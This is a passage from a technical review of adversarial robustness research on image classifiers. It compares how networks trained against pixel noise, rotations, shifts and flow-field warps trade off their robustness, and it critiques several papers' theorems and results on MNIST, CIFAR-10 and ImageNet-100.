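A network that withstands noise and rotations separately may still fail when an attacker uses both on the same picture. To keep the comparison fair, Tramèr and Boneh made the attacker split a single budget, with a fraction β for rotation and shift and the remaining 1 − β for noise. At β = ½ on MNIST, the attacker may rotate a digit by up to 15 degrees, shift it by up to 1.5 pixels and add noise of up to 0.15. The attacker can choose a different β for each picture, including 0 (noise only) or 1 (rotation and shift only).

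Mixing two kinds of Lp noise in this way does not help against a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If one noise pattern lowers the score by 10 and another lowers it by 8, half of each lowers it by 9, less than the first alone. One of the two at full strength always lowers the score at least as much as the mixture.

By Theorem 4, a linear classifier makes strictly more errors against an attacker who can mix noise and shifts than against one who must choose between them, provided that the strong feature has the largest weight, all weights are positive and N is greater than 2. This is because halving the allowed range of a shift need not halve the damage. The most harmful swap may be with the adjacent position, in which case the other 47 positions are useless to the attacker.

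The proof constructs an input that withstands either attack alone but not a mix of the two. Suppose the input's score is 1.1 and the classifier changes its answer when the score falls below zero. Full-strength noise lowers the score by 1, and so does the most harmful swap, the one with the neighbouring position. Either attack alone therefore leaves a score of 0.1 and fails. Reaching the neighbouring position uses only two of the 49 allowed positions, or 4% of the budget, so the attacker can also add noise at 96% strength. Together, the swap and the noise lower the score by 1.96 to −0.86, which changes the classifier's answer.

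Theorem 4 proves that the mixing attacker does better but doesn't show by how much. To test real networks, Tramèr and Boneh drew random rotations and shifts within the reduced range, ran the noise attack on each transformed image and kept the worst case for the network. The table gives the accuracy of the networks trained with the max strategy.

| Dataset and attacks | Worse of the two | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
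| MNIST, L∞ noise and rotation-translation | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ noise and rotation-translation | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ and L1 noise | 61.1% | 58.0% |

Letting the attacker also mix noise with rotation lowered accuracy by 21 points on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10, while mixing two kinds of noise lowered it by only 3. This agrees with the theory for linear classifiers, although the networks are not linear. A search over random rotations can miss the worst one, so the true accuracies may be even lower.

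### Both attacks at full strength

A rotated picture with faint noise looks the same to a person as one without it, so an attacker has no obvious reason to weaken the noise after rotating a picture. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (Rowe, Thérien and colleagues, 2022) therefore allowed both attacks their full budgets, with noise of about 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and the same ranges of rotation and shift as Tramèr and Boneh.

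In a similar artificial problem, they proved that no linear classifier can do better than guessing against this attacker if there are enough features and the strong feature can move to an eighth of the positions. The classifier's best option is to give equal weight to every position the strong feature might occupy, but the reversed weak features at those positions can then outweigh the strong feature. With 400 features, 50 reachable positions and η = 0.05, noise reduces the strong feature's contribution from 1 to 0.9, while the 49 weak features contribute about −2.45. Unlike Theorem 2, this result does not rule out a nonlinear classifier that does better than guessing.

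Rowe and colleagues trained their networks with TRADES, which combines the ordinary loss on the clean picture with a penalty like the one Yang and colleagues used for rotations. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, a grid of 300 rotations and shifts, and combinations of the two.

| Attack used in training | Clean | Noise | Rotation and shift | Worse of the two | Both at full strength |
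|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 84.9% | 56.6% | 18.5% | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Rotation and shift | 94.9% | 0.0% | 82.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Worse of the two | 84.7% | 54.8% | 77.4% | 53.7% | 20.4% |
| Both at full strength | 82.8% | 44.5% | 68.0% | 42.8% | 23.7% |
| Random choice of noise, rotation or both | 83.7% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 53.5% | 40.2% |

Training on the worse of the two attacks left the network 3.0 points short of the 56.6% reached by the network trained only on noise, compared with a shortfall of 5.3 points in Tramèr and Boneh's experiment. On MNIST, the shortfall was 2.6 points, compared with 7.6 in theirs. Doubling the noise budget on CIFAR-10 did not produce a larger trade-off, at least with this training method. The two experiments used different networks and grids, so the improvement may not be entirely due to TRADES.

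The same network had 20.4% accuracy when the attacker combined noise and rotation. A stronger noise attack lowered this to 14.3%. A network trained on a random choice of noise, rotation or both avoided much of this weakness (last row). It had 40.2% accuracy against the combination and lost less than a percentage point of accuracy under noise alone.

Surprisingly, the network that trained only on the full-strength combination did worse than the random-choice network in every column, including the attack it had trained on. A low score after joint training can therefore reflect a poor choice of training examples, even when a more robust network exists. The combined attack is also not exhaustive, because it picks the worst rotation before adding noise, and a different rotation might be worse with noise added.

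In *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (2022), Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues extended this kind of training to combinations that also change hue, saturation, brightness and contrast. They report robustness to every attack they tried on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, single or combined. Their attack uses PGD for each component. Gradients are poor at finding harmful rotations, so a grid search over the angle might find more errors.

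### Whether the trade-off is inherent

Theorem 2 proves that the conflict is unavoidable in the artificial problem for any network, training method or amount of data. Tramèr and Boneh warn that this problem is much simpler than real image data, so the result does not necessarily mean that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. They propose the weaker hypothesis that current networks rely on superficial image statistics that behave somewhat like the features in the artificial problem.

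Unlike the parts of an image, the toy problem's weak features are independent of each other, which matters for the proof. They form no shapes, so once the strong feature moves, nothing around it shows where it went. If a dog in a photograph moves three pixels to the left, it stays connected to its outline and is still easy to find. People can classify pictures with faint noise or a slight tilt, so the two requirements don't conflict for every possible classifier of photographs.

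In a footnote, Tramèr and Boneh describe a classifier that avoids the average trade-off on CIFAR-10. It checks for the black borders that a rotation or shift leaves, and passes pictures that have them to the rotation specialist and all others to the noise specialist. Each specialist deals only with the attack it trained on, and average accuracy is about 76.8%, compared with 73.0% for the best jointly trained network. The proof of Theorem 2 depends on the two attacks producing inputs that look the same, but here the black borders distinguish them.

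The avg network could have learned this rule but evidently did not, which Tramèr and Boneh take as a possible sign of a limitation in adversarial training. The two specialists together have twice as many weights, but lack of capacity is an unlikely explanation because both jointly trained CIFAR-10 networks reached 100% accuracy on the training set. What they learned did not fully carry over to new pictures. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks may have memorized training pictures because they could not find features robust to both attacks.

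The border check does not work on MNIST, where the background is already black, but rounding might. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so rounding each value to the nearer of the two removes most noise of up to 0.3. Tramèr and Boneh mention that this defence works well against L∞ noise. Rounding works wherever the digit is, so a network trained on rotations and shifts with rounded inputs would probably lose little of either kind of robustness. If so, the shortfall on MNIST would also come from what the networks learned, not from a limit set by the data.

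A reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, which accepted the paper, noted that the trade-off looked smaller on CIFAR-10, suspected that some results were peculiar to MNIST and questioned whether the toy explanation was sufficient. For noise and rotations, the datasets differ modestly, with the best average accuracy 5.4 points below the ideal on MNIST and 3.8 points below it on CIFAR-10.

The border check is a counterexample to the average trade-off, but it would make a poor defence. Against an attacker who chooses the worse attack for each picture, a picture counts as correct only if each specialist labels it correctly under its own attack. If the specialists' failures were independent, only 59% of pictures would meet that standard. An attacker who combines the attacks could do much more damage. A slight rotation creates a black corner, which sends the picture to the rotation specialist, and the attacker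 can then add noise that this network has no resistance to. In Rowe and colleagues' experiment, the rotation-trained network labelled none of the pictures correctly under the combined attack. The attacker could also fill the corners with a mirror image, as Engstrom and colleagues did in one of their tests, so that a rotated picture goes to the noise specialist.

Maini, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation type categorization for multiple adversarial perturbation robustness*, built a system on the same principle. One network identifies the type of attack, and a network specialized for that type then classifies the picture. They argue that an attacker trying to fool both stages has to compromise between them. Their system beat earlier joint training by more than 5 points against the worst of L1, L2 and L∞ noise, and they also report large gains on a wider set of attacks, including spatial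 ones. This is further evidence that training a single network jointly does not reach the best possible robustness to several attacks.

Tramèr and Boneh proved a near-total conflict only for the artificial problem. Their CIFAR-10 networks averaged more than 72% accuracy across the two attacks, where guessing among ten classes would give 10%. Some later researchers still treat the conflict as a general fact. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) cites Lp noise and rotation-translation attacks as a classic example of mutually exclusive perturbations, meaning that improving robustness to one inevitably reduces robustness to the other.

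## Does gaining spatial robustness cost pixel robustness?

Tramèr and Boneh measured the tradeoff in joint training at one noise budget and one range of rotations. In *Can we have it all?*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) gradually increased training on either noise or rotations and tracked robustness to the other. They concluded that each kind of robustness falls as the other rises, but their figures support this more strongly in one direction. Adding rotations to training clearly lowered accuracy under noise, whereas adding noise barely changed accuracy on randomly rotated photographs.

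### A theorem built on a cyclic code

Like Tramèr and Boneh, Kamath and colleagues start from an artificial problem with one strong feature and many weak ones. The label y is +1 or −1. The strong feature x₀ equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The d weak features are

x_t ~ N(2·c_t·y/√d, 1), for t = 1, …, d,

where c is a fixed list of +1s and −1s. A rotation becomes a cyclic shift: the weak features move along the list, and those that fall off the end return at the start. The strong feature stays in place, like the centre pixel of a turning picture.

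The list c comes from a cyclic code, a set of lists in which every cyclic shift of a member is also a member. Any two lists in the code differ in at least 3/8 of their positions. Without this pattern, all the weak features would have the same distribution and a shift would not affect the classifier.

If d = 400 and p is close to ½, x₀ is almost useless, and each weak feature averages +0.1 or −0.1 with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier can multiply each weak feature by its c_t and add them up. The sum averages +40 or −40 with a standard deviation of 20, so its sign is right 97.7% of the time. After a shift, at most 5/8 of the signs in c still match, so the sum averages at most 10 in the right direction and its sign is right at most 69% of the time. (Kamath and colleagues give a ceiling of 85% because their proof understates the variance of the shifted sum.) High accuracy on unshifted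 inputs therefore doesn't guarantee high accuracy on shifted ones.

Their main theorem relates accuracy under noise to accuracy under random shifts:

noise accuracy ≤ 1 − ((1 − p)/p) · shift accuracy.

If p = 0.6, a classifier with 90% accuracy under shifts can have at most 40% accuracy under noise. The noise attacker may change each feature by up to 4/√d, or 0.2 in the example, which is enough to reverse the average of every weak feature. The attacker can therefore make the weak features of a +1 input look like those of a −1 input at any shift, leaving only x₀ as evidence for +1. A classifier that is more accurate on shifted inputs than x₀ alone has to use the weak features, which are now evidence for the wrong label.

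However, the theorem does not force a choice between the two kinds of robustness. A classifier that uses only x₀ is right with probability p under either attack, because neither changes the sign of x₀. The bound is tight only when p is close to ½, and then no classifier can do much better than guessing under noise, whether or not it withstands shifts. The same bound holds with clean accuracy in place of shift accuracy, so most of the conflict is the older one between clean accuracy and robustness to noise. In Tramèr and Boneh's problem, by contrast, the spatial attacker displaces the strong feature itself.

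### Training on larger rotations

In their first experiment, Kamath and colleagues trained ordinary convolutional networks and rotation-equivariant ones on images rotated by a random angle, widening the range in steps from 0 to ±180 degrees. They then attacked upright images with PGD noise. They mostly report the share of images whose predicted label stays the same, so a wrong prediction that doesn't change counts as a success.

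On CIFAR-10, training a VGG16 network on pictures rotated by any angle raised its accuracy on randomly rotated pictures from 34.0% to 83.8% and lowered its clean accuracy from 92.9% to 85.0%. Noise of only 2/255 cut this network's robustness by more than 50%. Networks trained on smaller rotations resisted noise better. Kamath and colleagues found the same pattern with equivariant networks, with random shifts instead of rotations, and on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64-pixel pictures in 200 classes.

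On MNIST, as the range of rotations used in training grew from none to ±180 degrees, accuracy under PGD noise of 0.3 fell from around 65% to 20%. The average L2 size of the noise that DeepFool needed to change a label fell from about 5 to below 4.

These networks had little pixel robustness to lose. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, the VGG16 had 0.05% accuracy when trained without rotations and 0.00% when trained with them. The starting accuracy of 65% on MNIST is also suspiciously high, since Tramèr and Boneh's ordinary network had 0.0% at the same nominal budget of 0.3. Kamath and colleagues may have used a weaker attack, or they may have added the noise after rescaling the pixel values, which would make 0.3 a smaller change.

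Their adversarially trained networks provide better evidence. Adding full-circle rotations to PGD training lowered the VGG16's accuracy under noise of 8/255 from 44.9% to 32.8%. Raising the number of attack steps from 10 to 100 lowered both figures by less than two points, so the gap does not come from using too few attack steps.

Clean accuracy fell much further, from 80.1% to 54.6%, so accuracy under noise rose as a share of clean accuracy, from 56% to 60%. The network became worse at the whole task when it had to recognise every orientation through noise, rather than unusually sensitive to noise. A ResNet-18 lost less, falling from 47.7% to 38.0% under noise and from 83.7% to 65.3% on clean pictures. Extra width did not help a small fully connected network, which still lost about nine points under noise when Kamath and colleagues doubled the width of its layers.

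They added noise to every rotated picture, which may account for part of this loss. In Rowe and colleagues' experiment, this kind of training also reduced accuracy under noise much more than training that randomly chose between noise, rotation and both. The rotations in their experiment went up to only 30 degrees, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

### Training on stronger noise

In the second, reverse experiment, Kamath and colleagues trained networks on PGD noise with budgets up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and up to 0.4 on MNIST, then rotated and shifted the test images at random. As the training noise grew, these transformations changed the predicted label more often. TRADES training gave the same pattern.

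The loss in accuracy on photographs is tiny. On CIFAR-10 pictures rotated by a random angle between 0 and 360 degrees, the ordinary VGG16 had 34.0% accuracy and the one trained at 8/255 had 33.1%. Repeated runs varied by 0.5 to 0.8 points, so the difference could be chance. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 had 20.3% with ordinary training and 19.4% with noise training, even though noise training lowered its clean accuracy by almost 19 points. Both kinds of network had trained only on roughly upright pictures and did badly on most angles, so noise training had little accuracy to remove. The loss may be larger for small rotations, which Kamath and colleagues show only in plots.

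All these tests used random transformations, which cause far fewer errors than the worst ones found by a grid search, so Kamath and colleagues' 84% on rotated pictures is not comparable with any grid result. The tests also don't show how noise training affects worst-case accuracy. In Engstrom and colleagues' grid searches, noise training lowered accuracy sharply on MNIST but raised it slightly on CIFAR-10.

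### A curriculum for noise and rotation

Kamath and colleagues looked for a training method that would give both spatial and pixel robustness. Training in two stages failed because the second stage erased what the network had learned in the first. They then tried a curriculum, which starts with easy examples and moves on to harder ones.

Their method, CuSP, rotates each training picture by a random angle, adds PGD noise and trains on the result. Each time the learning rate drops, the range of angles widens and the noise budget rises. In the main version, the range goes from ±120 to ±150 to ±180 degrees and the budget from 2/255 to 4/255 to 8/255. The first change comes at epoch 75 of 120 (an epoch is one pass through the training pictures), so the network spends most of its training at the easiest level.

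The table gives results for the VGG16 on CIFAR-10, with noise of 8/255 and random rotations from the full circle.

| Training | Clean | Noise | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations | 85.0% | 0.0% | 83.8% |
| Noise | 80.1% | 44.9% | 33.1% |
| Noise, then rotations | 85.5% | 0.0% | 84.0% |
| Rotations, then noise | 81.0% | 45.8% | 33.2% |
| Noise on rotated pictures | 54.6% | 32.8% | 53.7% |
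| Rotations, then noise on rotated pictures | 60.3% | 35.9% | 59.0% |
| CuSP | 65.0% | 36.0% | 61.4% |
| Rotations, then CuSP | 66.6% | 37.2% | 63.0% |

Compared with plain training on noisy rotated pictures, CuSP gained 3 points under noise, 8 under rotation and 10 on clean pictures. When both methods started from a network already trained on rotations, the gains shrank to 1, 4 and 6 points. CuSP improved the trade-off, but the best CuSP network was still 8 points behind the network specialized for noise and 21 behind the one specialized for rotation.

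Using only the part of the curriculum that raises the noise budget improved scores by about 7 points on both clean and rotated pictures, but by less than 1 point under noise. Using only the part that widens the rotations improved scores by nearly 3 points under noise and 2 points on rotated pictures. Some of the improvement may come from ordinary tuning, since changing the learning-rate schedule alone raised all three scores of the plain method by 1 to 3 points.

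CuSP's advantage was less consistent on CIFAR-100. Starting from a rotation-trained ResNet-18, it had higher clean accuracy than the plain method and higher accuracy on rotated pictures (49.2% compared with 43.8%), but lower accuracy under noise (15.8% compared with 19.0%).

### Joint Adversarial Training

Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Joint Adversarial Training*, had combined noise with flow fields two years earlier. They found that training on warps could also raise accuracy under noise. Their warps moved each pixel of a CIFAR-10 picture by at most 0.3 pixels, about 1% of the picture's width, but they set no limit on how rough the warps could be.

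The attacked picture is

x' = T(x, ω) + δ,

where T warps the picture x with the flow field ω, and δ is noise of up to 8/255. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss for every displacement, scales each vector to the same length and moves the flow field in that direction. Any displacement longer than 0.3 pixels is then cut back to the limit. The attacker warps the original picture again with the new field, recomputes the gradient and takes a PGD step on the noise.

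The second gradient calculation matters because the best noise depends on the warp. When Zhang and Wang updated the warp and the noise from a single gradient, the trained network's accuracy under noise was 32.6%, compared with 64.0% for the full method. Running a complete warp attack followed by a separate noise attack gave 48.7%.

The table shows accuracy for a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. Test attacks took 20 steps, and training attacks took one, five or seven.

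| Training | Clean | Noise | Warp | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Noise, multi-step | 85.7% | 44.9% | 45.6% | 11.6% |
| Warp, multi-step | 91.0% | 18.7% | 70.8% | 13.4% |
| Both, multi-step | 76.4% | 50.4% | 60.2% | 29.6% |
| Noise, single-step | 91.1% | 58.4% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| Warp, single-step | 94.1% | 35.8% | 65.7% | 30.5% |
| Both, single-step | 92.1% | 64.0% | 68.0% | 53.1% |

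In both groups, joint training gave higher accuracy under noise than training on noise alone. The multi-step comparison is uneven because the joint method also used softened labels and training with warps ran for 300 epochs instead of 100. Joint multi-step training lowered clean accuracy by 9 points compared with noise training, and lowered accuracy under warps by 11 points compared with warp training.

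The single-step results look better but are less reliable. With 100 attack steps instead of 20, the joint network's accuracy under noise fell from 64.0% to 52.7%. The single-step noise network had 90.5% accuracy under FGSM, almost the same as on clean pictures, but only 58.4% under 20-step PGD. One rejected variant had higher accuracy under FGSM (95.5%) than on clean pictures (91.8%). These are typical signs that a network has learned to produce gradients that mislead single-step attacks, so a stronger attack might lower the scores further.

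Zhang and Wang's result is compatible with Kamath and colleagues' because small displacements and large rotations change a picture differently. A displacement of 0.3 pixels acts much like added noise in most of a picture, while a half-turn changes where the parts of an object appear. Zhang and Wang argue that noise and flow attacks share part of a common space. Their table supports this, since each specialist had some robustness to the other attack.

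### Pareto training

Sun and colleagues found that training networks with more PGD steps raised accuracy under flow attacks but tended to lower it under rotations and shifts of the whole picture. They concluded that robustness to noise and robustness to flow fields increase together, but that the trade-off between robustness to noise and robustness to rotations is fundamental.

For training, they built a combined spatial attack. The new sampling position of a pixel at (u, v) is

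A · (u, v, 1) + w(u, v).

The matrix A has six numbers and can shift, turn, stretch and shear the whole picture, and w is a flow field. The attacker runs PGD on both, with a separate limit and step size for each. Sun and colleagues plotted the loss surface of the combined attack and found it smoother than the one Engstrom and colleagues had found for rotations and shifts alone.

Their Pareto Adversarial Training uses four losses: one on the clean picture and one each under noise, flow fields and whole-picture transformations. A network is Pareto-optimal if no other network improves one of these losses without making another worse. For each batch of pictures, the program chooses weights α that minimise

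Σ_i Σ_j E[(α_i·L_i − α_j·L_j)²].

The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1, and the three weighted attack losses must add up to a chosen number r. These constraints keep any one loss from dominating. The program then updates the network on the weighted sum, and a larger r puts more emphasis on the attacks.

Each CIFAR-10 score below is a network's accuracy averaged over attacks of several lengths, up to 20 steps for noise and 15 for the spatial attacks. The scores apparently include only pictures that the network classifies correctly before the attack.

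| Training | Noise | Flow field | Whole picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.8% | 9.3% | 57.3% |
| PGD noise | 70.2% | 72.3% | 18.9% |
| Combined spatial attack | 12.1% | 83.6% | 41.0% |
| Max | 52.0% | 85.3% | 40.1% |
| Average | 49.7% | 79.9% | 65.0% |
| Pareto | 51.7% | 80.4% | 66.4% |

Pareto training beat simple averaging by only 0.5 to 2 points per attack. It helped more when Sun and colleagues doubled the training noise budget to 16/255. Pareto training then reached 71.7% clean accuracy versus 56.4% for averaging, and 59.7% versus 51.4% under whole-picture transformations, but scored about a point lower on the other two measures. However, the researchers trained Pareto networks at several values of r and did not similarly tune the averaging weights.

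The apparent trade-off between noise and rotation robustness rests on a gradient attack, which tends to overestimate the robustness of ordinary networks. Under Engstrom and colleagues' gradient attack, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network looked far more robust than a noise-trained one, but that advantage disappeared under grid search. The drop from 57.3% to 18.9% that Sun and colleagues report may have the same cause. In their table, training on the combined spatial attack, which includes rotations, also lowers whole-picture robustness from 57.3% to 41.0%, which would be strange if the ordinary network's score were accurate.

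The link between robustness to noise and robustness to flow fields also depends partly on attack strength. Sun and colleagues set a flow budget of 0.3, but each step on CIFAR-10 was 0.001, so 15 steps could cover only 0.015 unless the search started from a random field. If picture coordinates run from −1 to 1, that is about a quarter of a pixel. On Caltech-256 the steps were a hundred times smaller, and the total movement was about a sixtieth of a pixel in a 224-pixel picture. That would change even a sharp black-to-white edge by only about 0.017, roughly half of the noise budget in training, so a network that withstands the noise must also withstand the warp. The CIFAR-10 result is more informative, because moving a sharp edge by a quarter of a pixel changes pixel values by much more than the noise budget.

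Sun and colleagues explain the relationships using saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the network's answer. Networks trained on noise or flow fields relied mainly on object outlines, while those trained on rotations used pixels spread more widely across the image.

### Equivariant layers without adversarial training

Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, report that building rotation equivariance into a network's layers improves pixel robustness without adversarial training. Their most robust CIFAR-10 network has ten layers, all equivariant to quarter turns. Under PGD noise of 0.01, it had 65.0% accuracy, against 11.0% for an ordinary ten-layer network. At 0.05, the figures were 37.8% and 0.14%. An ordinary network with adversarial training did only slightly better, with 67.0% at 0.01 and 42.1% at 0.05.

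This does not directly contradict Kamath and colleagues, who found that pixel robustness fell when they added rotated pictures to training. Wang, Uddin and colleagues describe no such training and present their design as an alternative to data augmentation. They also do not report accuracy on rotated pictures, so their networks, which are equivariant only to quarter turns, may have gained pixel robustness without much spatial robustness.

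The gain is large enough to need stronger tests. At a budget of 0.03, close to 8/255, the equivariant network had 52.4% accuracy, more than the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reached with adversarial training. Wang, Uddin and colleagues used only FGSM and PGD and do not state how many steps PGD took. Both attacks follow gradients, so they can fail on a network whose gradients are misleading. An attack that needs no gradients, such as the one in AutoAttack, would help rule this out.

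They also found that a network combining ordinary, rotation-equivariant and scale-equivariant branches was the most robust of five designs on CIFAR-10. But on copies of the test pictures with fog, blur and similar corruptions, its average accuracy under noise of 0.01 was 2.95%, compared with 7.28% for the ordinary network. A simpler design without the scale branch reached 13.59%, so the benefit of equivariance depended heavily on the architecture and the test pictures.

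Their theory does not explain a large gain either. They prove that, under certain conditions, an equivariant network is equally sensitive to noise on a picture and on its rotated copies, though this sensitivity can still be high. A second theorem compares small changes along the path a picture follows as it rotates with changes that leave this path. Quarter turns produce four separate pictures and no continuous path, so this theorem does not apply to the networks in the experiments. According to the theorem, the network also remains sensitive to noise that leaves the path.

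### Transformations at test time

*Robust Perception through Equivariance* (2023) describes a way to avoid the loss of pixel robustness that Kamath and colleagues found when networks train on rotated pictures. Its method promotes equivariance at test time, separately for each attacked picture, so the network does not need that training.

The test-time defence in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* also leaves training unchanged. It works better with shifted copies of the image than with rotated ones, partly because undoing a shift realigns the network's internal features better than undoing a rotation does.

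Training on noise may also affect robustness to natural changes in the data differently on different datasets. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) analyses a classifier trained on examples perturbed using an earlier classifier's gradients. Such training can raise or lower accuracy on new kinds of data, depending on how well the features separate the classes and how strongly misleading features correlate with the label. The analysis covers changes in the data generally, not rotations in particular, but it gives a reason to expect different results on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

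## Defences tested on warps they were not trained on

A defender who trains a network on warps must guess which warps an attacker will use. Several groups have instead tried to make networks withstand many kinds of small change, then tested them on warps not used in training. The usual test is stAdv, the flow-field attack of Xiao and colleagues, at a setting of 0.05. The original 2018 work used that number as a penalty weight, but later studies use it as a bound on the warp, so their results are not comparable with the original ones. If the bound limits displacement in coordinates from −1 to 1, it allows 0.8 pixels on CIFAR-10.

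### Measuring a warp with LPIPS

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, proposed training against every change too small for a person to notice. No program can compute that set of changes exactly, so they approximated it with LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which compares a network's internal activations on two images.

At each position in a layer's feature maps, the network has one activation per channel. LPIPS scales this list of activations to length 1 and divides it by √(w·h), where w and h are the width and height of the feature maps. Joining the results from several layers gives one long vector, φ(x), and the distance between two images is

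d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂.

Suppose a layer has two channels with activations of 3 and 4 at some position. Scaling turns them into 0.6 and 0.8. If both activations halve, the scaled values stay the same. If they become 4 and 3, the scaled values become 0.8 and 0.6, so the distance at that position is 0.28. Laidlaw and colleagues mostly use five layers of AlexNet, an early image classifier, for which the distance cannot exceed √10, or about 3.2.

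Moving a sharp edge by half a pixel is a large change in an Lp norm, but it may change LPIPS only slightly, because a filter that detects the edge covers several pixels and still responds after the move. The shift is even smaller relative to the coarser feature maps of deeper layers. Faint noise in a clear sky can alter which channels respond most strongly there, and LPIPS magnifies the difference by scaling the channel responses at each position to length 1. LPIPS still compares feature maps position by position, so a 30-degree rotation should count as a large change.

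Measurements on ImageNet-100 fit this account. Laidlaw and colleagues generated images with five attacks and found that Lp distances varied widely between attack types, whereas LPIPS gave similar distances to attacks that were about equally visible. They measured visibility by showing people two images for a second each and asking whether the images were the same. People answered "different" for 17% of stAdv images at the 0.05 bound, 11% of images with L∞ noise of 4/255 and 4.1% of identical pairs. Across attacks and bounds, the average AlexNet distance correlated with visibility at 0.94.

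### Perceptual adversarial training

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) is ordinary adversarial training with a bound ε on LPIPS distance in place of a noise budget. For each training picture x with label y, the attacker looks for an image x' that maximises

L(x', y) − λ · max(0, d(x, x') − ε).

L is the loss, here the margin by which the highest-scoring wrong label beats the right one, and the second term penalises any distance beyond the bound. The attack adds slight random noise to the picture, then takes ten gradient steps. Before each step, it measures how fast the LPIPS distance grows over a short move along the gradient, then scales the step to cover the intended distance. The steps shrink by a factor of ten over the attack while λ grows from 1 to 10.

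The attacker changes pixel values directly, without computing a flow field. But a slightly warped image is close to the original in LPIPS distance, so the allowed set contains many images that a warp could also produce.

The table gives accuracies for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, with budgets of 8/255 for L∞ noise and 1 for L2 noise. In the last column, a picture counts as correct only if the network withstands all four attacks, which are L∞ noise, L2 noise, stAdv and recolouring. PAT-AlexNet measures distance with a separate AlexNet, and PAT-self measures it with the network being trained.

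| Training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | stAdv | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L∞ noise | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| L2 noise | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 4.0% |
| stAdv | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% | 0.0% |
| All four, max strategy | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 21.4% |
| PAT-self | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 21.9% |
| PAT-AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 27.8% |

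Noise training gave very little protection against stAdv, and stAdv training gave almost none against noise. Both PAT networks had some resistance to every attack. PAT also did slightly better against all four attacks together than joint training on them did, and took about a quarter as long to train.

PAT-AlexNet withstood the stAdv attack better than the network trained on it. Laidlaw and colleagues suspected that training on a wider set of changes helps a network generalise to new images. When they trained another network on stAdv at twice the bound, its accuracy was 76.1% against the original attack and 83.9% on clean images. So PAT's advantage came at least partly from stronger training attacks, and a defender who knows which warps to expect can still do better by training on them.

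On ImageNet-100, the L∞ budget was 4/255 and the L2 budget was about 4.7. The last column also includes the JPEG attack.

| Training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | stAdv | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L∞ noise | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| L2 noise | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 22.8% | 12.3% |
| stAdv | 77.1% | 2.6% | 1.2% | 65.3% | 0.6% |
| PAT-self | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 51.3% | 32.5% |
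| PAT-AlexNet | 75.7% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 39.0% | 25.5% |

L2 training protected against warps much better than L∞ training, as Kang and colleagues had found with Elastic on the same dataset. PAT-AlexNet had about the same clean accuracy as the L2-trained network, matched it under noise and was 16 points more accurate under stAdv. This is stronger evidence for PAT than the CIFAR-10 table, where the network with the best stAdv result was 13 points less accurate on clean images than the L2-trained network.

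How much PAT helps against warps depends heavily on the bound. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, report a PAT-AlexNet network with a bound of 0.5, which completes this comparison on CIFAR-10:

| LPIPS bound | Clean | L∞ | stAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.6% | 38.8% | 5.8% |
| 0.7 | 80.0% | 35.5% | 33.2% |
| 1.0 | 71.6% | 28.7% | 64.5% |

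Doubling the bound from 0.5 to 1.0 raised accuracy under stAdv by 59 points and lowered accuracy under noise by 10, so greater resistance to warps again came with less resistance to noise. At 0.5, PAT was no better against stAdv than L2 training. Laidlaw and colleagues calculated that the images from their test attacks lay at an average AlexNet distance of 1.13, close to the bound of 1.0 that worked best. A defender facing unknown attacks would not know which bound to choose.

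PAT networks are also weak against a thorough search within the LPIPS bound. A slower version of the training attack, which tries five values of λ and pulls the result back inside the bound, cut the most robust network's accuracy to 9.8% on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on ImageNet-100. Some of the images that fooled the network may be warps that stAdv didn't find, though many are probably other kinds of change.

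### Penalising variation under noise

Dai and colleagues keep noise as the training attack and add a penalty on how much the network's features vary under it. Their measure, called variation, is

V = E[ max ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ],

where x₁ and x₂ are any two noisy versions of the same picture within the budget, and h(x) is the network's list of features. In the main experiments, h(x) is the logits. If noise can move the two logits of a small network to (3, 2) or to (6, 0), both versions get the same label, but the distance between them is 3.6. Adversarial training alone may accept this, whereas the penalty pushes the network to bring the two outputs together.

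Dai and colleagues prove that the loss under an unseen attack exceeds the loss under the training attack by at most a constant times the variation under the unseen attack. The defender can't measure that variation, so the argument also needs what they call an expansion function, which guarantees that variation is low under the unseen attack whenever it is low under the training attack. They prove that one exists for linear features and Lp noise. For warps, the best support is the first-order argument from the section on ADef, which covers only tiny displacements.

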